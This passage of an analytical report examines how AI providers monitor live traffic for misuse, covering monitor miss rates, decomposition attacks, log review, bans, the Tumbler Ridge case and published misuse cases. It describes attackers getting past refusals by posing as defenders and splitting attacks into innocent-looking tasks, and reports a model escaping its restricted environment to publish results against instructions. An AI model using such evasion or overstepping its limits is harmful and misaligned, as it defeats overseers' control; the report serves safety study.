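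Karne allowed each monitor a false-positive rate of 1 percent, which makes his results look better than they would in production. Anthropic's latest system flags about 0.05 percent of queries. When Karne lowered the limit to 0.1 percent, his seven monitors missed between 298 and all 344 of the requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording. The results also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the limit. When he set the 1 percent limit on a different collection of chats, WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258.

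The results may also not apply to commercial models. Karne studied open-weight models, as did Mishra and colleagues, without the account checks and other safeguards of a commercial service. A commercial model may refuse more of the indirect requests, leaving fewer for the monitor to catch. All three papers are recent preprints, and Karne's covers only single requests in English, not harm spread over several requests.

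A provider could answer much of this question with its own data. Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged queries without blocking them during their December 2025 trial, so the company should be able to count how many of those queries Claude itself refused. That count would show how many flags were redundant, but not how many harmful answers the classifiers missed.

To measure the misses, a provider would have to run harmful requests in several wordings with the classifiers off and publish how many the model answers. It would then have to report the share of those answered requests that the full system stops at its live threshold, separately for each type of harm, and the false-positive rate on real traffic at the same threshold. By the rule of three, the provider would need about 300 answered requests without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that the system misses no more than 1 percent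 of such requests. If the model answered as often as Gemma did, getting 300 answers would take about 16,000 blunt requests but only about 570 indirect ones.

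## Searching stored logs and acting on what is found

A harmful answer that gets past the blocking classifiers normally stays in the provider's logs, where reviewers can still find it. Reviewers also have more information than a classifier does during an exchange, including the user's requests from previous weeks and similar requests from other accounts.

### From a stored exchange to a case

The search starts with automatic labels. OpenAI produces them with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Most misuse is too rare to show up often in a random sample, so it makes sense for the provider to examine exchanges with suspicious labels first. A random sample is still useful because it can include misuse that the automatic labelling missed.

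A language model can summarise the selected conversations, and software can group the summaries by topic or by account. Grouping by account works only if the provider can tell which exchanges come from the same user. OpenAI asks other companies to attach safety identifiers to their users' requests, which helps, but it does not require them to. A company also has to send the same identifier separately for each of OpenAI's interfaces and for each session. If it doesn't, one person's requests can look like several people's.

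Human reviewers at OpenAI then refer cases with signs of serious real-world harm for a deeper investigation, which assesses the overall risk against structured criteria.

Some cases start with a tip from outside, as when Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors were misusing its models. A tip makes the search much easier because investigators know which account or behaviour to look for, so they have far fewer harmless exchanges to rule out.

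### Finding patterns that nobody has named

Automatic labels mostly find what someone has already defined. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool that groups conversations by subject without a preset list of harms. Anthropic contrasted it with red-teaming, which relies on knowing in advance what to look for. *Clio* (2024), the paper that presents the tool, compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

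Clio has four stages, which *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper on extracting private information from this kind of tool, sets out:

1. A language model describes each conversation briefly. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces the instructions for one such description. They ask for at most two sentences, with no names, places or other proper nouns. They also tell the model to assume neither good nor bad faith and to be specific about anything potentially harmful.
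2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into groups. It assigns each description to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. A third model writes a summary of each group.
4. A fourth model grades each summary for privacy from 1 (it contains direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (it contains only general details).

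One pattern Clio revealed was a network of accounts producing spam to push websites up the search rankings. Each request looked harmless, since asking for blog keywords is normal. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, the abuse became clear only when someone looked at the accounts together. A red team would have had little chance of finding it before launch, because the model did nothing wrong in any single exchange.

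Clio was 94 percent accurate in a test on synthetic conversations, which is good evidence that it can describe what people mostly use a model for. But that figure doesn't measure how much of the misuse Clio catches, and misuse could matter a great deal even if it made up a tiny share of the conversations. Clio also filters out groups that are too small, to protect the people in them, so it is much better suited to finding a spam network than a lone attacker.

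Later work has concentrated on privacy. *Urania* (2025) describes Clio's protections as heuristic, because they depend on how well language models remove and recognise private details. *CanaryBench* (2026) offers a way to test how much private information leaks into summaries of this kind. Urania instead provides a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Take any set of possible reports, and let *P* be the chance that the tool produces one of them from the full data. Let *P*′ be the same chance after removing one record, such as a single conversation. The tool is differentially private if

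*P* ≤ *e*^*ε* × *P*′ + *δ*

and the same holds with *P* and *P*′ swapped, where *ε* and *δ* are small numbers that the designer chooses. With *ε* = 1 and *δ* close to zero, one conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

This protects users well, but it leaves almost nothing in the report about any single dangerous conversation. To find one, a provider needs a separate search that keeps the link to the account, and must protect privacy there by limiting who can see the results.

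### Harm divided into innocent-looking steps

The spam network spread its activity over many accounts. A single user can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, which researchers call a decomposition attack. A monitor that checks each message separately may miss the attack.

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues includes 582 of these attacks, each a harmful task divided into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless sequences for comparison. Google's Gemma 4 played the AI agent carrying out the requests and also made up the results of the agent's actions. In one example, the agent sends a phishing email at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A second version of each harmful task mixes in unrelated harmless requests.

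The table shows how well four monitors did when Gemma also served as the monitor. Each could flag at most 10 percent of the harmless sequences. A flag counts as timely if it comes after the agent's first harmful commitment but before the attacker's goal is complete.

| What the monitor judges | Recall | First flag is timely |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 78% | 33% |
| The overall aim, from the whole history | 96% | 17% |
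| The agent's latest action, given the whole history | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that another model picked from the history | 93% | 50% |

Reading the history improves recall, but how much depends on the model. On the version without the added harmless requests, recall rose from 90 to 97 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and from 35 to 95 percent with Mistral Small 3.2. Mixing in harmless requests lowered the Gemma monitors' recall by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

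The monitor with the highest recall had the worst timing because it usually flagged conversations too early. That is a serious fault in a blocking classifier, which would interrupt people before they had done anything harmful. It matters less in log review, where a reviewer can read on to see how the conversation ended. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data. Choosing them on separate data lowered the figures by about 12 points on average.

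The recall figures probably overstate how well this would work on production traffic, most obviously because of the false-positive rate. If one conversation in 10,000 were a decomposition attack, a monitor with 96 percent recall that flagged 10 percent of harmless conversations would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

Many of the steps are also less innocent than the name suggests. A monitor that reads one message at a time still catches 78 percent of the attacks, because the agent usually does something recognisably harmful at some point, such as sending the phishing email. The researchers left 105 of the 1,164 harmful sequences out of the recall figures because the agent took no concretely harmful action in them. A monitor would depend most on the history in those cases.

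Each attack in the benchmark is also contained in a single transcript. When an attack's steps are in separate conversations, a provider has to link them before any monitor can read them together. Even then, giving the monitor more history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that only saw more of the history missed it, and the only monitor that caught it tracked how suspicion built up.

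### Turning a find into a better defence

A confirmed case is useful as training data, but a provider needs many examples, and they are rare. If one text in 10,000 is harmful, people would have to label about a million random texts to find 100 harmful ones. If 5 percent of the texts that an existing classifier scores highly are harmful, labeling 2,000 of those would be enough to find 100.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI repeatedly searched production data for texts to label and retrained its classifier on them. OpenAI chose some texts with high scores, some with scores close to the threshold, where the classifier was least certain, and some at random. The random ones matter because a search guided only by the classifier's scores will keep missing harmful texts that the classifier confidently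 scores as harmless. Clustering and outside tips also help find those texts.

A provider that has just discovered a new jailbreak may have only one example of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model write many variations on each observed attack and trained defences on those. Their best method was to retrain a classifier that screens requests. With one example of each type of attack, this cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of less similar ones by a factor of more than 15.

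These results suggest that a provider can fix a known weakness quickly, which is a strong argument for monitoring even when it finds only a few cases. But the provider still has to find the first example. Retraining can also cause new false alarms, as it did in Karne's experiments, so the provider needs to test each new version on ordinary traffic before using it.

The same cases can go into the tests for the next model, as OpenAI already does with difficult conversations from production. It is best to keep some of them out of the training data. Otherwise the next model may pass the tests because it has learned those examples, and still fail on similar ones.

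### Warnings, bans and appeals

Providers can also act against the user. People who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material can face a warning, a temporary suspension and, after repeated violations, permanent removal, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026).

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. This total is a poor measure of how much misuse its monitors found, because it includes people who broke other rules, such as those on which countries may use Claude. Banned users filed about 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans, equal to 11 percent of the number of appeals, up from 3 percent in the previous six months. The increase could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or corrected more of them.

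The reversals suggest that Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts. If users who did not appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably much too high, since people have more reason to appeal when they have done nothing wrong. But even 42,000 wrongful bans means many people lost access to a tool they may have needed for work.

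A ban also doesn't stop someone from going to another company, so providers have a reason to share what they find. Sharing works best for known images of child abuse. Once someone has confirmed an image and added its fingerprint to a shared list, any company with the list can detect copies. This method, called hash matching, produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to NCMEC, the US centre for missing and exploited children, in the first half of 2026. Classifiers that look for new images produced 2,018.

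OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports for the same period. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image, so this is not a count of offenders. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to the police.

Conversations are harder to share this way. The same violent plan can be worded in many ways, so it has no fingerprint for another company to match. Anthropic publishes reports on the threats it finds. Other companies can learn from them what to look for, but they still have to do the searching themselves.

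### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", which its threshold for a referral required.

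Some OpenAI employees urged the company's leaders to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026). The user had reportedly described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. People suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

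Van Rootselaar also had a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public.

Monitoring detected the first account early. The later problems were the decision about the police and the failure to connect the second account to the first. Neither a better classifier nor more red-teaming before launch would have solved the problem with the police decision. Red-teaming tests how a model answers, but the warning sign here was what a particular person wrote.

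OpenAI has since changed how it decides whether to refer users to the police. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and the company can refer someone even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. She also promised a direct contact with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds in the automated systems. In April, OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact the company could notify if they seemed to need support.

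It is less clear when the new rules began and which cases they cover. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", but Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer. The minister said OpenAI would review older flagged cases under the new standard, but *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

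The government of British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that a single call to the police might have prevented the attack, as Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers argue that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school and that usage fell from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

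The missing school name is a weak argument against reporting the account to police. Mother Jones reported that the banned account had discussed an attack on a real, well-known shopping mall, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. Police could have looked into that without knowing about any school. But they might have visited the account's owner in June 2025 and found no grounds to act, so nobody can say with confidence what a report would have changed.

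In November 2026 OpenAI asked a US federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech. The plaintiffs compare ChatGPT to a psychotherapist, who in California can have a duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

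Outsiders have had little evidence to judge the decision by. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI also tried to keep the chat logs sealed, but the US judge ordered their release on 8 December, with some redactions.

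### The cost of reporting more people

A lower threshold for calling the police would catch more people like Van Rootselaar, but it would also send officers to the homes of people who were writing a thriller or venting their anger. OpenAI cited this risk as a reason for caution after the shooting, telling CityNews that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that over-enforcement raises privacy concerns (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026).

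The problem is worse because so few users plan attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a billion users are planning one. If OpenAI reported 80 of them and wrongly reported only one in 100,000 of everyone else, the police would receive about 10,000 false reports, or 125 for each real one. Reporting might also discourage some users from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people it could have directed to help.

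A mistaken report to the police is harder to put right than a mistaken ban, because a provider can restore an account after an appeal but can't undo a police visit. This justifies requiring stronger evidence to call the police than to close an account, and a careful human review before any call. It doesn't justify waiting until a user has named a target and a date, which OpenAI no longer requires.

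Canadian critics disagree about what most needs to change. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) calls for companies to be more open about their decisions instead of reporting more people. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for internet policy, says the law should specify what AI companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. It objects that restricting who may use chatbots would not settle this.

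## What live monitoring has found that earlier testing did not

Providers have published many cases of misuse that they discovered after launch. To judge each case as evidence, it helps to know whether the provider had foreseen this kind of misuse, what led to the discovery, how long the misuse had gone on, and whether the provider prevented harm or only stopped more of it. Few of the published accounts include all four details.

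### GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

The oldest record of live monitoring covers the first two years in which outside developers could use GPT-3. In that time OpenAI detected and stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse the model. It had not anticipated some of this misuse, and had underestimated how common other kinds would be. Its examples include medical spam and racist role-play, but it doesn't say which of them it failed to anticipate and which it underestimated. More red-teaming would not have corrected those underestimates, because testers' requests don't show how often the public will make similar ones.

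OpenAI had also first designed its detection system around its early worries, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model, and had to adapt the system as other cases came in. It took longer to act on some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

Real use in a pilot study also showed that the cap on output length had little effect on how often people broke OpenAI's rules. The company came to believe that short posts that spread or draw attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

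OpenAI gives no dates for individual cases and doesn't explain what detected them. The record is good evidence that live use can show a provider where its expectations were wrong, but it doesn't show how much harm people did before the company noticed.

### An espionage campaign built from ordinary tasks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

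Anthropic had foreseen the general danger. Its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and in June 2025 it had found a less automated campaign in which people directed the intrusions themselves. In the new campaign, Anthropic was struck by how quickly these capabilities had developed at scale.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks. The group got around this by claiming to do defensive work and by splitting the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic doesn't report whether its red team had tried anything similar before launch. Testers who judged the tasks one at a time would probably have found nothing wrong with them, since security firms ask for the same help every day.

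The attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than a person could type them. A monitor can measure the volume and speed of requests without judging whether any single one is harmful, but legitimate coding agents can also work very fast.

Anthropic gives no start date, but it acknowledges that the deception worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign. The investigation then took ten days, and the company banned accounts as it identified them. By then the group had stolen data, and there are signs that it had handed its access to other teams. A ban can't recover the data or close a way into a victim's network. Monitoring ended this group's use of Claude and may have spared some of the 30 targets, but it came too late for others. Claude's mistakes also gave the victims some protection,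 because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

### Later cyberattacks

Other attackers soon used similar methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, GTG-20006, has methods and targets that match Russian state espionage. It went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

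GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless it is paid. GTG-50014 took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records.

Anthropic doesn't disclose what led it to either group or when their use of Claude began. The best clue is that the criminals used one stolen access key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. That is a long time given that they once went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A provider's daily log search would fall within a three-hour attack only one time in eight, even if it detected all the misuse in the logs.

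Anthropic had described the same method in November 2025, before these attacks, and had improved its cyber classifiers in response to GTG-1002. The later thefts suggest that finding a kind of misuse in live traffic isn't enough to prevent it from happening again, although Anthropic may have stopped many similar attempts early without publishing them.

Google caught one such project sooner. A spy group with links to China used Gemini to design software that would probe a target's systems, analyze the results and choose its next step. The group had only tried to build the software when Google disabled the associated assets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). This is one of the few published cases in which a provider probably prevented harm. Still, the group could have continued with another company's model, and the article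 doesn't explain how Google discovered the work.

### Harm that no single exchange contains

Fraud can consist entirely of exchanges that a provider would normally allow. Anthropic found a China-based studio that used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps, which advertised their service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person.

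The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. No exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its private reasoning, for instance when a user mentioned a serious illness, but stayed in character. A red team that asked Claude to play a character would have found both the request and the answer acceptable, because the harm came from what the studio told its customers.

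Anthropic says it often disrupts accounts like these through general checks for account abuse, because most of them belonged to networks that resell access. Those checks depend on how someone obtained an account, so they can work even when nothing in the conversations looks suspicious.

In one of the few cases for which the same report gives a start date, a small team began using Claude in mid-May 2026 to write software for drones that could choose and attack targets, including people. Anthropic, which believes the team had ties to a Russian university, found it through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. The report covers activity up to August, so the work had gone on for three and a half months at most. Eight of the team's nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who checked one at random would probably have seen nothing suspicious.

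### Five biology cases

Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of the potential misuse of its own platform to develop biological weapons. All five of its cases involve working scientists, and it does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries.

In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier stopped someone from getting Claude's help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic had foreseen this kind of request, and the classifier blocked every related exchange. Reviewers investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

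Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Red-teaming could not have revealed this, because it concerned who was using the model. The case also shows that flags on unanswered requests can be worth keeping, since a blocked request led to the rest of the findings.

The platform was harder to stop than to find, because the operator was back within days of Anthropic banning the accounts. In the chikungunya case, the classifier prevented one piece of assistance, but the research continued, and Claude later gave editorial help with documents that described the work in milder terms.

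In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude before Anthropic discovered the activity in May 2026, all of them with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two weaker models with lighter safeguards.

Anthropic knew about this gap. Its earlier evaluations had shown that models of this generation were far from able to give an expert meaningful help with dangerous research, so it had concentrated on keeping information about known weapons from novices. After reading the exchanges, the company judged that Claude had mostly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. If so, the live traffic supported the earlier decision.

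Anthropic also argues that its classifiers forced the researcher to use weaker models. This is plausible, but Anthropic describes no blocked attempts on a stronger model, and the researcher might have chosen weaker ones for other reasons.

In the other three cases the classifiers stopped little or nothing. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifier let the work through because it was dual-use and its stated purpose was benign. Two other researchers used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports for a national research programme.

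Anthropic had deliberately left most of this work outside the classifier's scope. It banned the two toxin researchers in May 2026 for using Claude from unsupported countries, not for their research. Someone doing the same research in a supported country might have broken no rule. These cases therefore don't count as misuse that testing missed and monitoring caught. They are better evidence of the problem with the virologist, whose requests look the same whatever their purpose.

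One way around that problem is to start with the account instead of the request. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity it associated with the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts, few enough for specialists to read closely. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. However, the method depends on knowing which institutions to search for and on users revealing where they work.

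### Influence operations and scams

OpenAI's recent reports show mixed results from using monitoring to find influence operations, a harm the company had expected since before GPT-3.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who wanted to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but the user later returned for help polishing status reports about it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026). The model's training succeeded in producing the refusal, and the status reports then showed OpenAI a much larger operation, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Banning the user removed only one of the operation's tools, since attackers may use several AI models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

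The February report also covers a scam, apparently from Cambodia, that lured Indonesian men to a fake dating service and then persuaded them to make ever larger payments. ChatGPT wrote promotional material, helped with the romantic messages and advised the scammers on their taxes. Here too, monitoring found the scam only after it had victims, and OpenAI estimated that it might be defrauding hundreds of people a month.

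The cases OpenAI published in October 2026 had gone further. Accounts from Russia helped run a fake research institute in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-level scale of impact, its first case at that level, because there was evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly on its material. Much of what OpenAI knows about the operation comes from internal reports that the operators wrote with ChatGPT. These reports are unreliable, since the operators also asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for.

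A separate operation from Iran used ChatGPT to edit articles and offer them to real news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), OpenAI found almost 100 articles published between July 2025 and October 2026, so the operation ran for about 15 months. The accounts may not have used ChatGPT that whole time, but monitoring didn't stop them at the start. Editors often make harmless requests for help improving articles about wars, so this kind of misuse is hard to recognise from the text alone.

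### The cases side by side

| Case | Foreseen? | What detected it | How long it ran | Effect of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: medical spam, racist role-play | Partly at most | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Ended it |
| GTG-1002: espionage | Yes, but not its speed | Sustained activity | Start not disclosed | Ended it after a handful of break-ins |
| GTG-20006: espionage | Yes, from GTG-1002 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Ended it after thefts |
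| GTG-50014: data theft | Yes, from GTG-1002 | Not disclosed | At least three weeks | Ended it after thefts |
| Google: attack software | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Probably prevented harm |
| Fake dating apps | Similar case in 2025 | Not disclosed | At least two weeks | Ended it after 25,000 people had taken part |
| Chikungunya grant | Yes | Blocking classifier | Blocked at once | Prevented some help; research continued |
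| Bird flu research | Yes, gap accepted | Not disclosed | Several weeks | Ended it; help was limited |
| Smallpox-family grant | Classifier allowed it | Not disclosed | About an hour | Came after the draft was complete |
| Venoms and toxins | Yes, gap accepted | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Ended it with bans based on location |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Model refused planning, then edited reports |
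| Russian research institute | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Ended ChatGPT's part after politicians had commented |
| Iranian articles | Yes | Not disclosed | About 15 months | Ended ChatGPT's part after almost 100 articles |

In most of these cases, the provider had foreseen the general type of harm. It learned from live traffic who was causing the harm, on what scale, and how they combined requests that looked acceptable. The table contains little direct evidence that monitoring caught a new jailbreak after a red team had searched for one and failed.

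### How far to trust the published cases

Providers choose which cases to publish, and they have interests of their own. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. The biology cases also support policies the company favours, such as keeping customers' data and reserving advanced biology for vetted users. In June 2026 OpenAI publicised an operation from China that had targeted OpenAI and American data centres, although the company found no sign that the operation had spread beyond the operators' own activity. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* reports that Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warned against reading too much into an early OpenAI report on influence operations.

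Because of this selection, the table can't be used to estimate how often monitoring succeeds. The bias could go either way, since a provider may leave out embarrassing failures but also has little reason to write up an account that it banned after one clumsy request. Selection matters much less for whether monitoring can ever find something that testing did not, because one genuine case is enough to show that it can. The providers have also included unflattering details, such as the break-ins by GTG-1002 and the platform operator's return within days.

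Outsiders can partly check whether some of these cases are genuine. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a Russian operation that promoted a supposed research body called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI began by investigating AI-written social media posts and found a much broader operation, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. The institute's website listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, but none of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Microsoft had independently described the hotel wifi attacks that GTG-20006 used, and anyone can look up the articles by Iran's invented journalists.

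The biology cases are much harder to verify because Anthropic withholds almost every identifying detail. It has a good reason, since naming the scientists could put them in danger, but it could still let an independent specialist read the records in confidence. Even in the better-documented cases, outsiders can confirm that an operation existed but not what detected it or how soon.

A list of successes also leaves out every operation that the monitors missed. Providers could make a rough estimate of how many they missed from cases that other people discover. In the spring of 2026, for example, a criminal used an AI coding chatbot to plan and carry out the theft of thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated after the criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems. Help Net Security's report doesn't name the chatbot,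 but its provider could check whether its monitors had flagged the activity.

With enough such cases, a provider could estimate its recall, the share of misuse it catches. If outsiders found 40 operations on their own and the provider had already flagged 10 of them, its recall for operations of that kind would be about 25 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 13 to 42 percent. The estimate would not apply to misuse that leaves no victim or public trace, which outsiders rarely find. But it would be more informative than another list of bans, and none of the reports discussed here includes such an estimate.

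The reports also rarely compare a case with the tests before launch. OpenAI made that comparison for a different kind of failure, in which a model misbehaved without a malicious user. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a staff trial of a model that can work alone for very long periods. Although told to post its results only to an internal channel, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then published the results on a public website. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such failures, partly because earlier models gave up sooner. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When it replayed some of the incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged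 the ones they missed to be minor. This is unusually direct evidence that live use can expose what testing missed, but it comes from a small, closely watched group of employees rather than millions of outside users.

A provider could do the same for misuse by publishing, for each case, whether the harm was on the red team's list, whether testers had tried the same method, and whether the model had resisted it. The answers would hardly matter for some cases, because no test of a model could have uncovered a network of virologists, but they would matter a great deal for GTG-1002. If testers had never given Claude a long attack broken into small pieces, a better red team might have found the weakness before launch. If they had tried this and Claude had refused, the case would be much stronger evidence that monitoring catches misuse that even a well-designed test can miss.

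## Traffic that providers do not see or store

In every case in the previous section, providers could inspect at least some of the traffic. Other traffic gives them less information, because they have agreed not to store it, can't tell who sent it or never receive it.

| Gap | Does blocking work? | Does log review work? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Yes | Only on what remains, such as classifier flags |
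| Cloud partners | Yes | Depends on the model and the contract |
| Resellers | Yes | Finds harmful exchanges but not the person behind them |
| Stolen keys | Yes | Only if the misuse stands out from the owner's work |
| Moving to another provider | Only at the provider that refused | Each provider sees a part |
| Downloaded open-weight models | Only if whoever runs the model adds it | Not for the developer |

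### Zero data retention

Providers can still block misuse under zero data retention, because a classifier needs the text only while the model is answering. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that already run on this traffic, one exchange at a time. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that it can review them manually, because US law requires it to report them.

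Log review is more limited, but providers can still do some of it. The checks send OpenAI a signal about the type of activity they found, and a provider can count such signals per account without having the text. In the earlier invented example, counting flags was enough to find 18 of 20 attackers. But the provider's staff can't read a flagged exchange to rule out a false alarm, and they can't search old traffic after learning about a new kind of misuse. Anthropic could check eleven months of its contractors' exchanges only because the transcripts still existed.

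No provider appears to have published what share of its traffic is under zero data retention. It is offered to businesses, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans. It therefore probably doesn't cover most of ChatGPT's billions of daily messages.

The next table gives the terms for business customers in late 2026. They come from OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

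| Models | Usual storage | Least storage a customer can get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Up to 30 days | None, with OpenAI's approval |
| Most Claude models | Up to 30 days | None, by agreement |
| Claude Fable | At least 30 days | None, for a limited time and only for some customers' internal use |
| Claude Mythos | At least 30 days | 30 days, in the customer's own cloud |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts only, up to 90 days | None, the default under a Master Agreement |
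| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Up to 30 days, in the customer's environment | No exemption listed |

A Master Agreement is a contract that some customers have with Google in place of its standard online terms. Google probably knows these customers better than its other customers, but thieves can steal their keys too.

Customers can end up with reduced logging even if their data isn't unusually sensitive. A business that wants OpenAI to store its data in Canada, Japan or any other region outside the United States must first get approval for a control that limits what goes into the abuse logs or who can read them.

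### Required storage for the most capable models

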